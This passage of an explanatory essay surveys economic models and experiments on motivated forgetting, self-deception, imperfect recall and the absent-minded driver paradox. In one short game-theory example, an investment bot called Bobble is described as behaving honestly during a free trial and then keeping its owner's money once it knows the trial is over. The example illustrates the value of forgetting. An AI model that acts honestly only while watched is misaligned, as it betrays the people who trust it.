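at every cost. If the inequality is reversed, honesty is better. When β is one half, the right-hand side is 3. Doubling the cost must then make it more than eight times rarer, so that a distrustful later self seldom faces work hard enough to put it off. When β is 0.8, the right-hand side rises to 6, which makes denial harder to justify for someone with more self-control. If all costs up to some maximum are equally common, denial is always harmful.

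The model also shows how most people can overrate themselves without reasoning incorrectly. In the earlier example, 1,000 people have abilities of 0.9 or 0.4, with an average of 0.5. If those with bad news forget it three quarters of the time, 800 people recall no news and estimate their ability at 0.525. All 800 think they are above average, although only 200 are. The 600 who have forgotten bad news overestimate themselves by 0.125 each, and the 200 with high ability underestimate themselves by 0.375 each, so the errors cancel out. Bénabou and Tirole mention a survey in which 94 percent of college professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. Such a finding doesn't by itself prove that people misjudge evidence, and the answers may also reflect a wish to impress the interviewer.

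### Darwin's rule

Charles Darwin guarded against this kind of forgetting. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote at the start of their article, he described a "golden rule" he had followed for many years. Whenever he came across a fact or thought that conflicted with his general results, he noted it "without fail and at once", because he had found that he forgot such facts far more easily than favourable ones.

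Darwin used the rule to protect his scientific conclusions, but it would also help the person in the project example stay motivated. If they always write down bad news, a blank page means that their ability is 0.9. The later self can trust the blank page and work, so the earlier self gets 1.2 instead of 0.

The rule has to be in place before the news arrives, because an earlier self that has just learned that its ability is 0.4 would gain 1 by leaving the page blank just this once. If the later self suspects that the notebook has such gaps, a blank page is no longer reliable evidence that there was no bad news. The rule therefore needs the words "without fail", and a person who doubts that they can follow it that strictly may need someone else to keep the record. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends and therapists can do this by remembering facts that the person has a motive to forget.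 They can also point out to someone in denial that a more honest habit would sustain itself. But a person who faces easy days three quarters of the time would lose 0.05 by following Darwin's rule.

A person might also want to commit to forgetting. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse games in which a player can take a pill that erases chosen information but not the knowledge of having taken it. They have artificial agents in mind, because secure hardware can delete data in a way that others can verify. One use they describe is a sale in which the buyer inspects information and then forgets it if they decide not to pay. In the project example, a device that randomly erased bad news 37.5 percent of the time would achieve the same 1.5 as the examiner's rule, provided the earlier self couldn't adjust it afterwards.

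### When good news leaves a memory too

Much of the trouble in Bénabou and Tirole's game arises because the good news is only an absence of bad news, so someone with high ability has nothing to remember that would prove it. Suppose that person had passed a test and could be sure to remember it. Their later self would work whenever it remembered passing and would treat a blank memory as a sign of low ability. Forgetting bad news would then achieve nothing, and the earlier self would get 1.2.

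*Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2021) studies a game of this kind, in which a person can choose to remember or forget any piece of news, good or bad. Both selves want the same thing, so present bias plays no part. The person may want to forget because beliefs can be pleasant or painful in themselves. For several broad classes of such preferences, Hagenbach and Koessler find an equilibrium in which the person remembers everything, because the later self would assume the worst about anything it couldn't remember.

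This equilibrium generally breaks down if memory sometimes fails by accident, because the later self can no longer assume that a blank memory hides the worst news. Suppose that a person's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that they care only about how high they think it is, and that they accidentally forget a quarter of what they try to remember. They will then deliberately forget any score below one third. A blank memory implies an average score of exactly one third, so forgetting raises their estimate only if they scored below that. If accidents happen only 1 percent of the time, the person still deliberately forgets scores below about 0.09.

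Forgetting may also lead to bad decisions, and Hagenbach and Koessler show that this affects which news people forget. If forgetting does little harm to their decisions, people remember only news that is good enough. If it does a lot of harm, they may remember very good and very bad news and forget what lies in between. For example, a patient might remember a test result that calls for urgent treatment but forget one that is only slightly worrying.

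*Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review by Amelio and Zimmermann (2023), describes a model by Chew, Huang and Zhao that also allows people to invent good news. If the earlier self can turn a blank into a remembered success, the later self has reason to doubt its happy memories as well as its blanks. Amelio and Zimmermann explain that forgetting bad news is less valuable when people can also invent good news, so a stronger present bias no longer always leads to more distortion. In this model, people with no present bias may also deceive themselves if they care enough about their self-image.

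### Many memories instead of one

So far the person has had only one piece of news to remember or forget, but most people judge their ability from many experiences. In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) show that even a large number of experiences doesn't correct for a selective memory if people are unaware that their memory is selective. Their model treats selective memory as a fixed trait, not a choice, and assumes that people reason as if only what they remember had happened.

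In one example, a person passes half of their tests and remembers every pass but only 80 percent of the failures. After 1,000 tests, they remember about 500 passes and 400 failures, so they think they pass five times out of nine. More tests only make them more confident in this figure, because they forget new failures at the same rate as old ones.

The error can also make them underrate other people. Suppose this person shares projects equally with an equally able colleague, and half of the projects succeed. To reconcile that record with an inflated view of their own ability, they have to conclude that the colleague's ability is only four ninths. If they can choose how to divide the work, they will give the colleague less of it. The colleague then has less influence on the results, so the person has to rate the colleague even lower to explain the failures.

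Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest that managers could reduce the bias by delivering criticism together with praise for something unrelated. The praise makes the experience less unpleasant, so the person is more likely to remember it. Their view of their own ability should then become more accurate. The praise would not have this effect on someone who was overconfident for reasons unrelated to memory.

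The people in this model are fully credulous, but Leung (2026), in *Memory Manipulation*, shows that suspicion may not protect people either. In Leung's model, an outsider such as an advertiser changes how easily a person recalls different memories, and the person knows this and corrects for it. As with an honest signalling rule, such manipulation cannot change what people believe on average, but it can change which people believe what.

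Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each relevant memory points the right way 80 percent of the time. The manipulation leads people to recall 90 percent of the memories that favour the claim and 10 percent of those that don't. Someone who has only one memory and can't recall it will reason that a favourable memory would probably have come to mind. They put the chance that the claim is true at 26 percent instead of 50, so the manipulation backfires. In Bénabou and Tirole's game, the later self is suspicious of a blank memory for the same reason.

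Suppose someone has 100 memories about a false claim. About 20 favour it and 80 don't, but the person recalls 18 favourable memories and 8 unfavourable ones. They know they have probably failed to recall some unfavourable ones, but they don't know how many memories they have, so they allow for the number that people typically fail to recall. If they have far more memories than most people, this allowance is too small, and they can become almost certain that the claim is true. Leung proves this on the assumption that few people have very many memories. If enough people do, each recalled memory is also evidence of many more that the person can't recall, and the allowance may be large enough.

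## What experiments show about motivated forgetting

Ike's joke works only if he fails to recognise his own invention when he reads it weeks later. Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996), in *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*, tested something similar on a larger scale, though with only two diarists. Over five months, the diarists recorded events and thoughts, some true and some made up. Seven months later, they tried to tell the true entries from the made-up ones.

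They recognised most of the true entries but also accepted some of their own inventions, more often invented thoughts than invented events. They tended to remember real events as experiences they could relive, whereas the inventions they accepted felt merely familiar or produced no particular feeling. These results suggest that Ike has a better chance of deceiving himself than the diary keeper does, because his claim to have been brilliant in class is closer to a thought, while the diary keeper has to be wrong about an appointment, which is an event.

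The diarists knew that many of the entries were false and were looking for them, whereas people who trust their diaries don't check. But the diarists had written so many false entries that no single one stood out, as it might have if it were the only one. They also had no reason to want the false entries to be true. The experiment therefore shows that a planted record can fool its author, but not that wanting to believe the record makes this more likely.

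Larsen and Conway (1997), in *Reconstructing Dates of True and False Autobiographical Memories*, asked two diarists who had followed the same procedure to date every entry they believed was real. The diarists dated the real entries more accurately than the false ones, but did better than chance on both. People can thus assign an invented event a plausible place in their past, which would make it more convincing.

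Ordinary forgetting also makes a forged diary entry harder to detect. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, Storms (2024) tested his memory of 2,691 diary notes he had written over 24 years and never reread. He remembered fewer than two thirds of the events. Someone who can't remember writing an old entry therefore has little reason to suspect that it was forged.

### Bad feedback fades faster than good

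The best evidence that a motive affects memory comes from experiments on feedback. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people an intelligence test and put them in groups of ten. Each person then learned whether they had done better or worse than each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Two people with the same score could get different feedback, so chance as well as ability determined who had something unpleasant to remember.

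In an experiment by Zimmermann, people at first adjusted their beliefs about their performance after both good and bad feedback. A month later, the good feedback still had an effect, but people who had received bad feedback had returned to the beliefs they held before the feedback. Zimmermann asked another group to recall the feedback itself, and they remembered good feedback more accurately than bad.

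Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated this experiment with students in Lyon. In the group closest to the original, 89 percent of students who had received good news recalled it correctly a month later, compared with 75 percent of those who had received bad news. The effect replicated, but the gap of 14 percentage points is less than half the size of the original one. In a survey of 753 people in the United States, who had to remember their feedback for only ten days, the figures were 73 and 64 percent.

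Inattention can't easily explain the gap, because participants had to repeat the feedback as soon as they received it. Prati and Saucet were mainly interested in whether mood explained it. People in a good mood remember pleasant things more easily, and most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. The researchers therefore showed some students a comedy before the memory test and others scenes from films such as *Schindler's List*. If mood were responsible, the second group should have remembered bad news better than good.

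After the distressing scenes, 88 percent correctly recalled good news and 77 percent correctly recalled bad news, although this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The survey gives firmer evidence. Among people whose usual mood was below the median, 74 percent recalled good news and 63 percent recalled bad news. Mood therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap in recall, but ruling out one alternative does not prove that people forget because they want to.

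### Forgetting or not saying

A person who gives a flattering answer may have forgotten the truth or may prefer not to admit it. Researchers usually pay for accurate answers to discourage people from hiding what they remember. Prati and Saucet paid €2, which may not be enough to make someone report an embarrassing result. When Zimmermann offered a much larger reward, the gap in recall between good and bad news shrank. Judging by Prati and Saucet's comparison with their own results, it fell from more than 28 percentage points to about 7.

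A larger reward at the time of the test can't bring back a memory that no longer exists, so some people who would normally have got their bad news wrong must still have been able to retrieve it. Either they hadn't tried hard to recall something unpleasant, or they remembered it and were unwilling to say so.

Amelio and Zimmermann review several other studies that varied the payment. Gödker and colleagues let people choose between a risky stock and a safe bond, showed them the stock's returns, and tested their memory either at once or a week later. People who had bought the stock remembered too large a share of its gains, which led some to reinvest when they shouldn't have. Saucet and Villeval asked people to recall how much their choices had given to another player. Müller asked people in Kenya how many children they had wanted ten years earlier and compared the answers with what they had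 said at the time. Those who had since had more children than they wanted tended to overstate how many they had wanted.

| Study | What people had to recall | What payment for accuracy did |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann | Feedback on an intelligence test | A much larger reward shrank the gap |
| Gödker and colleagues | Returns on a stock they had bought | A much larger reward removed the bias on average |
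| Saucet and Villeval | What another player had received | A reward improved recall only among people who had chosen fairly |
| Müller | How many children they had once wanted | A reward made no difference, though it improved recall of neutral facts |

In the studies of test results and investments, people could often recall the unwelcome information when they had enough reason to. The results from Kenya look more like real forgetting. But after ten years, many people may look at the family they now have and infer what they must have wanted. This would produce the same error without any wish to feel better about the past.

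### Remembering successes that never happened

People may also remember good results they never had, as in the model where an earlier self can invent good news. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2020) tested this with questions from an intelligence test. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, participants returned months after the test and saw six questions with the correct answers, four from the test and two new. For each question, they could say that they had answered it correctly, had answered it wrongly, had never seen it, or didn't remember.

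Participants were more likely to forget questions they had failed than questions they had solved. They also claimed to have solved questions they had failed or never seen. These flattering errors occurred 25 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the type, and were more common than the corresponding unflattering errors.

Inattention alone can't explain why someone would claim success on a question they never saw. Guessing is harder to rule out, because someone who solved most of the test and is paid for accuracy might sensibly answer "correct" when unsure, and a question may look easier with its answer printed beside it. The link with present bias is more suggestive of motivated forgetting. People with a stronger present bias were more likely to have false memories of success, as one would expect if such memories help them motivate themselves. But they were no more likely to simply forget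 their failures, and forgetting is the kind of distortion that Bénabou and Tirole's model describes.

### Managers, students and investors

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied store managers who received regular feedback and had good reason to pay attention to it. Their employer, a chain of food and drink stores, ranked them every quarter and paid them bonuses based on their rank. Each manager received the full table and discussed it with a superior. About two months after one set of results, the researchers asked 239 managers to state their rank without looking it up. Managers could earn $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the truth.

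The best performers remembered their results accurately, but the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. If the errors had been random, the best performers would have understated their rank, and managers in the middle would have been as likely to understate theirs as to overstate it. The managers also predicted their rank in the coming quarter. Compared with a forecast based on past results, 48 percent were overconfident and 21 percent underconfident. Managers who remembered their past results as better than they were were especially likely to be overconfident. Those who had seen many rankings were about as overconfident as the rest.

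Huffman and colleagues kept the answers confidential, so managers had little reason to lie to impress their employer. But $1.50 is a weak incentive to write down a disappointing number. It is also unclear whether flattering memories cause overconfidence. A manager who has forgotten their rank but thinks highly of themselves will guess a high one, and the same self-regard will inflate both the memory and the prediction.

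Roy-Chowdhury found a similar pattern among teenagers asked about their mathematics grades. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, the students remembered their grades as better than they were, and their later self-confidence depended on the remembered grades rather than the real ones. Nobody paid the students for accuracy, so some may have been boasting. The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?* describes three studies of about 900 investors, who remembered their past investments as better than they had been and were overconfident about future ones.

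### Forgetting one's own dishonesty

People's memories also favour them when they have treated someone badly. In Saucet and Villeval's experiment, participants made 12 choices between a fairer and a more selfish division of money. Eight minutes later, they remembered the other player's share more accurately when they had chosen the fairer option. There was no such difference when a computer had made the choices. Carlson and colleagues asked people to recall how generous they had been on average. Those who had given less than they considered fair overstated their generosity, while those who had met their own standard did not.

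Because these tests came within minutes, the results may reflect attention more than forgetting. A person who takes the larger share may avoid looking closely at what is left for the other player, much as the diners who took a blank sheet avoided learning about calories.

In a study with a three-week delay, Galeotti and colleagues (2020) tested whether people forget their dishonesty for comfort or because forgetting is useful. As Amelio and Zimmermann describe it, participants mentally chose a section of a wheel, then saw a number from 1 to 6 appear on each section and reported the number on theirs. Higher numbers paid more. Participants could easily cheat because nobody could check which section they had chosen. Each participant played 20 rounds, and the researchers classed someone as dishonest if their reports were too high to be plausibly due to luck.

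Three weeks later, participants had to recall how often they had reported each number. Just beforehand, the experimenters told one group they could give back part of their earnings and encouraged them to do so if they had cheated. Dishonest people in this group made larger memory errors than people in control groups who had been unable to cheat, but dishonest people who received no such request did not. *Essays on the Behavioral Economics of Motivated Memory* (2019), a thesis that covers the same research, concludes that the wish to feel better is not enough to distort memory, but that people distort it when they need an excuse.

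This conclusion may be too strong. The errors were larger than the control group's in one condition and not detectably larger in the other, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two conditions. Also, the people who were asked to give money back may not have forgotten anything. Someone who remembers cheating and wants to keep the money can pretend not to remember, and will lose only the payment for accurate recall.

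The timing also limits what this experiment can show about influencing a later self. The participants learned three weeks after cheating that they would need an excuse, so they can't have planned for it when they cheated. If their memories changed at all, it was because of what they wanted when they were trying to remember.

### A plan or an accident

None of these experiments shows someone setting out to mislead their future self. The diarists forged entries deliberately, but as part of a study. In the other experiments, researchers infer a motive from the direction of people's errors, which can be the same whether or not anyone intended them.

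*Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases* (Conlon, 2024) shows how people can come to remember their past too favorably without intending to. Participants named nine classes they had taken at school or college, four or five of which had gone well and the rest badly. They then talked to a chatbot about three of the classes, and in most cases chance determined whether these were three successes or three failures. A week later, they could name 72 percent of the classes they had talked about but only 46 percent of the others.

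Before the conversations, participants said which classes they would rather discuss. About 45 percent preferred successes and 10 percent preferred failures, while the rest were content with a random selection. More than half of those who chose successes explained that they liked thinking about them or didn't want to dwell on failures. A person who keeps recalling successes for either reason will remember them better, even if they never meant to influence what they would later believe.

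Conlon also told half of the participants in advance that they would be paid for accurately judging how many of the nine classes had gone well. People who understood how the conversations would affect them, and wanted to be right, should have been less keen to discuss only successes. The warning made no difference to what they chose. Only about 3 percent of those who received it mentioned their later memory or beliefs when explaining their choices.

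Other results make people look more calculating. The gap in Zimmermann's experiment also shrank when participants knew from the start that they would have to report their beliefs again a month later. An earlier self that weighs the benefits of forgetting against the drawbacks would be expected to behave this way. But Conlon points out that people can take more care to remember when accuracy is rewarded, even if they never chose to be inaccurate before. The classes in Conlon's study mattered little to anyone's self-image, so people might be more strategic about results that hurt their self-image.

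A plan to forget would also need a method that works. Psychologists have tested one method by asking people to keep a word out of mind whenever they see a cue for it. In some experiments, people later had more trouble recalling the suppressed words, but recent work has increased doubts about how reliable this effect is. Avoiding reminders and dwelling on something else seem more promising, and people do both without any plan.

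In Conlon's model, people who deliberately chose rosy beliefs because they enjoy having them are worse off when someone corrects those beliefs. People who acquired such beliefs by accident benefit from the correction, because they can now make better decisions and have already had the pleasure of reminiscing.

### Whether people make allowance for their memories

The students in Lyon would have had reason to distrust a blank memory, as the suspicious later self does in Bénabou and Tirole's model. If equal numbers received good and bad news, and everyone who failed to recall it correctly remembered nothing, there would have been 25 blanks after bad news for every 11 after good news. A student who drew a blank should therefore have thought it 69 percent likely that the news was bad.

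Zimmermann's measurements of beliefs suggest that people don't allow correctly for their own forgetting. Suppose that everyone starts out thinking they have a 50 percent chance of being in the top half of their group. Half then receive good news, which raises their estimate to 60 percent, and half receive bad news, which lowers theirs to 40, so the average stays at 50. If those with bad news later return to 50 while the others stay at 60, the average rises to 55, which Bayes plausibility rules out for people who allow correctly for forgetting. The study may have missed a small lasting effect of bad news, but in this example the effect would have to be as large as that of good news to bring the average back to 50.

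Conlon tested more directly whether people allow for the bias in their memories. Among participants who had talked about successes, 63 percent of the classes they could remember were successes, compared with 42 percent among those who had talked about failures. The first group estimated that 62 percent of all nine classes had gone well, and the second estimated 45 percent. The groups' estimates therefore differed by almost as much as their memories. Participants had money at stake and knew which classes they had discussed, but they corrected for the bias only slightly, if at all.

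These participants were almost fully credulous, but they may have had little reason for suspicion. The experimenters had chosen the topic for most of them, so their earlier selves had not been trying to mislead them. People who know they tend to avoid bad news might be more careful. None of these experiments measures how much people discount a memory they know they had a motive to distort.

Believing flattering memories can also keep people from making commitments they need. Sial and colleagues (2023) compared 1,292 gym members' memories of their visits with the gym's records. Amelio and Zimmermann report that members who overestimated their past attendance also overestimated how often they would go in future, and were willing to pay less for incentives to attend. They were no more present-biased than other members, but more naive about their bias. Their flattering memories did not help them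 exercise, and made them less likely to see that they needed the incentives.

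## When being misinformed helps an agent whose goals do not change

An earlier self that shares its later self's goals has less reason to mislead it. By Good's theorem, free information can't make such an agent worse off on average. But this assumes the later self uses the information well, remembers what it knew, acts where others can't tell what it believes, and doesn't care about its beliefs for their own sake. If one of these assumptions fails, a false belief might help even though both selves want the same thing.

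### The clock set ten minutes fast

People often set a clock wrong to correct for their own bad judgement. Schelling, in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, observes that people who are always late set their watches a few minutes ahead "to deceive themselves". Schelling (1980) repeats the example but says more cautiously that they do it "in hopes of fooling themselves".

Suppose a woman has to be at work at nine and wants to be on time. She thinks the journey takes 20 minutes, but it takes 30, so she leaves at 8:40 and arrives at 9:10. If her clock is ten minutes fast and she trusts it, she leaves at 8:30 and arrives at nine. Her false belief about the time cancels her false belief about the journey. But if she remembers that the clock is fast and subtracts ten minutes, she is late again. So the trick works only while she has forgotten the offset or doesn't think of it, as with the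 woman in Mele's example who reads out the time from her fast watch.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, argues that it is better to change a decision rule than to distort the information it uses. He imagines someone who looks at a thermometer every day and dresses too warmly. They could make it read five degrees too high, but then it would show 35°F when the temperature was 30°F, and they would leave their potted plants out to freeze. Changing their rule about when to wear a sweater would keep the plants safe. Similarly, a fast clock might get the woman to work on time but also make her call a colleague ten minutes before they had agreed to speak.

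Pinker makes the same point about confidence. Suppose a person takes risks only if they think the chance of success is above 50 percent, although anything above 30 percent is worth trying. They will turn down a venture with a 35 percent chance unless they overestimate the chance as, say, 70 percent. Lowering their threshold to 30 percent would solve the problem without a false belief. Doubling all their estimates would also lead them to accept ventures with a 26 percent chance, which they should refuse.

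Pinker's argument is about how evolution would have designed a mind, and he doesn't show that an actual person can change a bad rule. Someone who has failed for years to leave home earlier can still set a clock fast. This is then a second-best remedy, and it makes most sense if few other decisions depend on that clock.

### A clock with an unknown error

A person can avoid subtracting a clock's offset by not knowing what it is. Suppose a woman has a meeting on the hour but wrongly thinks that nothing important happens in the first ten minutes. She believes she gains 1 for each minute she delays before ten past and loses 9 for each minute after. With an accurate clock, she arrives at exactly ten past.

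Now a friend sets her clock fast by somewhere between 0 and 20 minutes, with every offset equally likely. She knows this but not the actual offset. She delays until the clock shows 12 minutes past, when there is a one-in-ten chance that the true time is later than ten past. On average, the true time is then two minutes past the hour. If her earlier self wants her there on the hour and minds earliness as much as lateness, the average error falls from 10 minutes to 5.2.

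A reader of Crooked Timber's *Probabilistic Alarm Clock* (2007) objected that the owner of a random clock would correct for its average error. Another reader replied that this would sometimes make the owner late. If the owner in the example corrected for the average, she would arrive when the clock showed 20 past, and half the time she would arrive after ten past, which she wants to avoid.

The Browser's *Thinking Fast And Slow* goes further and suggests that anyone wearing such a watch must logically treat it as accurate. That is roughly right only if being late is much worse than being early. The woman with the meeting acts as if her clock were two minutes fast. If each minute after ten past carried a penalty of only 1, she would subtract the full ten minutes, and the random clock would not make her any earlier on average.

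The random clock is a garbled signal, like an examiner's report of "pass" or "fail". Unlike the clock set ten minutes fast, it doesn't require a false belief about the time, and its owner can know exactly how it works. But she has to avoid other clocks. She would do better if she learned that the first ten minutes matter, because she could then use an accurate clock to arrive exactly on the hour.

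### The absent-minded driver

An agent may judge well but have a poor memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows this when he makes his plan.

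Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has to follow the same rule at both. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and its value is then 4/3.

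When he reaches an exit, the plan can look wrong. Of every 30 trips on which he follows it, he reaches the first exit 30 times and the second 20 times. He should therefore think there is a 60 percent chance that he is at the first exit. If he now reconsiders p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The second part is the payoff if he has already passed the first exit. The formula favours continuing with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3.

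| Chance of continuing at each exit | Value when planning in the bar | Value on the road, given a 60 percent belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the road, a change of plan appears to raise the driver's payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he makes this change on every trip, his average payoff falls from 1.33 to 1.0. His goals have not changed, and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit, so he has learned nothing new by reaching one.

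Piccione and Rubinstein consider another way for the driver to form his belief, which counts each trip once and divides its probability equally among the exits he reaches on it. The chance that he is at the first exit is then two thirds instead of 60 percent, and the plan still looks wrong to him. It looks right only if he is certain that he is at the first exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein also report a puzzle, noticed by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, about how much the drive is worth. In the bar, the driver would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the drive. At the first exit he would refuse that price because he now values the plan at 1.6, even though he always knew he would reach it.

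### What the driver can decide at an exit

Most replies to the puzzle depend on whether the driver at one exit can also decide what he will do at the other. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argue that he can't. They accept that planning and acting involve different considerations but deny any paradox. They say he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

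Itzhak Gilboa reaches the same answer by dividing the driver into two agents, either of whom may reach an exit first. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that people can and should always describe decisions so that nobody faces the same decision point twice on one path. If both agents must follow the same rule, they do best by continuing with probability 2/3. But the two-agent game also has an equilibrium in which one always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the driver could never achieve, so Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that the game is the same problem as the driver's.

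If the driver's decision at one exit does determine what he does at the other, the only plan he would never want to change is to exit with probability 5/9. Calculated in the bar, before he sets out, that plan's expected payoff is about 1.19, which is less than the best plan's. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a response to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein say they are still unsure how to resolve the conflict. They see no reason to rule out a driver who thinks about changing his plan for both exits. However, they had earlier written that following the best plan made in advance is "obviously the normative rule".

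The disagreement has continued. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) raises the possibility that either absent-mindedness doesn't fit classical decision theory or the usual tree diagrams can't represent every decision. It restates Gilboa's version of the problem in a more general framework.

The driver's case shows that an agent's plans can be inconsistent over time without any change in its goals, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to misinform its later self. If the driver insists on reconsidering his plan for both exits, a sign reading "first exit" at each would make him certain that he was at the first, and he would keep to the plan worth 4/3. But anyone who could put up signs should make them accurate, because the driver would then pass the first exit, take the second, and get 4. If he can have only one note, which he will read at both exits, a truthful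 one can instruct him to continue with probability 2/3 and not to recalculate.

### How much a better memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much forgetting hurts an agent by dividing the payoff the agent could get with perfect recall by the payoff it gets without. The driver would get 4 if he could remember passing an exit and gets 4/3 if he can't, so the ratio is 3. It can be much larger. In one of the paper's examples, a player called Lenny must choose left for the first half of a series of rounds and right for the rest, but his memory is reset after each round. He would always succeed if he could remember, but without memory the best he can do over four rounds is toss a coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/16.

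For a lone agent, perfect recall never lowers the best payoff it can achieve, because it can ignore whatever it remembers. But Berker and colleagues find that recall can create new ways to fail if each self treats the others' choices as fixed. A self may avoid a good option because it expects a later self to spoil it, so the later self never gets the chance to do otherwise. The best plan is still available in such cases, but the selves fail to coordinate on it.

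Recall has no value to a lone agent if chance plays no part and the agent never faces the same decision point twice without knowing it, because the agent can work out in advance what to do. Otherwise, finding the best plan may be difficult. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that the task is equivalent to maximising a polynomial. The driver's 4p − 3p² is a simple case with one variable, but other cases have many.

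In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) calculate the largest factor by which information could raise an agent's payoff, across all possible payoffs, when the actual ones are not yet known. For a buyer who can't tell a good used car from an equally likely bad one, a perfect inspection could at most double the payoff. They prove that this factor is harder to compute for recall than for perfect information if no path takes anyone through the same decision point twice. An earlier self may therefore struggle to work out which memories are worth preserving.

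### Forgetting that makes others trust an agent

Perfect recall can leave an agent worse off when another person responds to it. In their 2024 paper, Berker and colleagues describe Alice and an investment bot called Bobble. Alice gives the bot a free trial and lets it manage her money if it behaves honestly. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over has a reason to stay honest, since cheating might get it caught before there is anything to steal. Alice can therefore trust it. A bot that remembers the trial would behave well until it had her money and then keep it. Alice foresees this and leaves, so both are worse off.

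Schlegel and Sun, who work on secure hardware that can erase memories, point out that a negotiator who verifiably forgets past offers can't use them to build a reputation for toughness, which might prevent long delays before a deal. An auctioneer who forgets the losing bids can't exploit them afterwards. These agents benefit because others know they have forgotten. They don't need to believe anything false, and a bot that only pretended to have forgotten the trial would give Alice no reason to trust it.

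### Believing a falsehood in order to convince others

A false belief may be more useful when an agent has to persuade someone. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) propose that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. People who know they are lying may give themselves away, and must keep track of both the truth and the lie. People who believe what they say avoid both problems and may face less retaliation if others find out it was false. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they should, which brings many social benefits.

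Suppose a salesman gains 10 if he sells a worthless device. If he knows it is worthless, a customer believes him half the time. If he sincerely thinks it works, a customer believes him 70 percent of the time, so his false belief raises his expected gain from 5 to 7. But if the belief also leads him to buy one of the devices himself and lose 3, he would have done better to lie knowingly. He would do best if he believed in the device while selling it but not while deciding whether to buy one.

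Von Hippel and Trivers think a divided mind can do something like this. They suggest that a person might be unaware of a memory or attitude that still influences them. An earlier self could try to get the same result by planting a false record and having a friend reveal the truth after the sale, so that the false belief would last only as long as it was useful.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), using two experiments with 688 participants in all. After a difficult mental task, they told half of the participants that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. When asked privately, these participants rated their performance more highly than the rest did. The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback, which made some more confident by chance, and those participants were more persuasive.

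The experiments therefore support two parts of the theory. The prospect of persuading someone made people more confident, and confidence made them more convincing. The private ratings matter because participants had no audience to impress when they gave them. But the experiments don't show that anyone still knew the truth at some level, or that people planned to mislead themselves.

Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and van der Weele studied more experienced persuaders in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). At international debating competitions, organisers assign each team a side at random. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their side and became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers.

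The random assignment is good evidence that having to argue for a position changes what people believe. It is less clear that this happens because belief makes them more persuasive. Debaters prepare by looking for arguments on one side, so they may remember more of those, much as the people in Conlon's experiment remembered the classes they had discussed. This would produce the same bias even if sincerity had no effect on the judges.

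If the theory is right, people should deceive themselves more when a lie is riskier. Hui Jing Lu and Lei Chang (2014) tested this by having people deceive someone of either higher or equal status. They reported that those who deceived someone of higher status were temporarily worse at remembering the truth. This fits the theory, but lying to a superior may also be more stressful, and stress can interfere with memory.

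Pinker accepts that an audience can make self-deception worthwhile, because the audience's interests differ from the speaker's. He objects when psychologists extend the theory to people who are only being optimistic or trying to motivate themselves. Such people have nobody else to fool, so a better decision rule would serve them as well as a false belief. He also reserves the term "self-deception" for cases in which one part of the mind has accurate information and controls what another part learns. By that definition, a person who overrates their appearance and has no accurate view of it anywhere in their mind is just mistaken.

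The benefit also depends on how the audience interprets sincerity. Customers who know that salespeople talk themselves into believing in their products will treat a sincere recommendation as weaker evidence. The salesman might still need to believe in the device, because visible doubt would ruin the sale, but his belief would persuade fewer people.

### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

A false belief can also be good for someone because it makes them happy, even if they have nobody to persuade and nothing to do. Sammy, the mathematician who invents a past for himself, is an extreme example. George Akerlof and William Dickens applied a similar idea to ordinary work in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). They assumed that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend to keep a belief once they adopt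 it.

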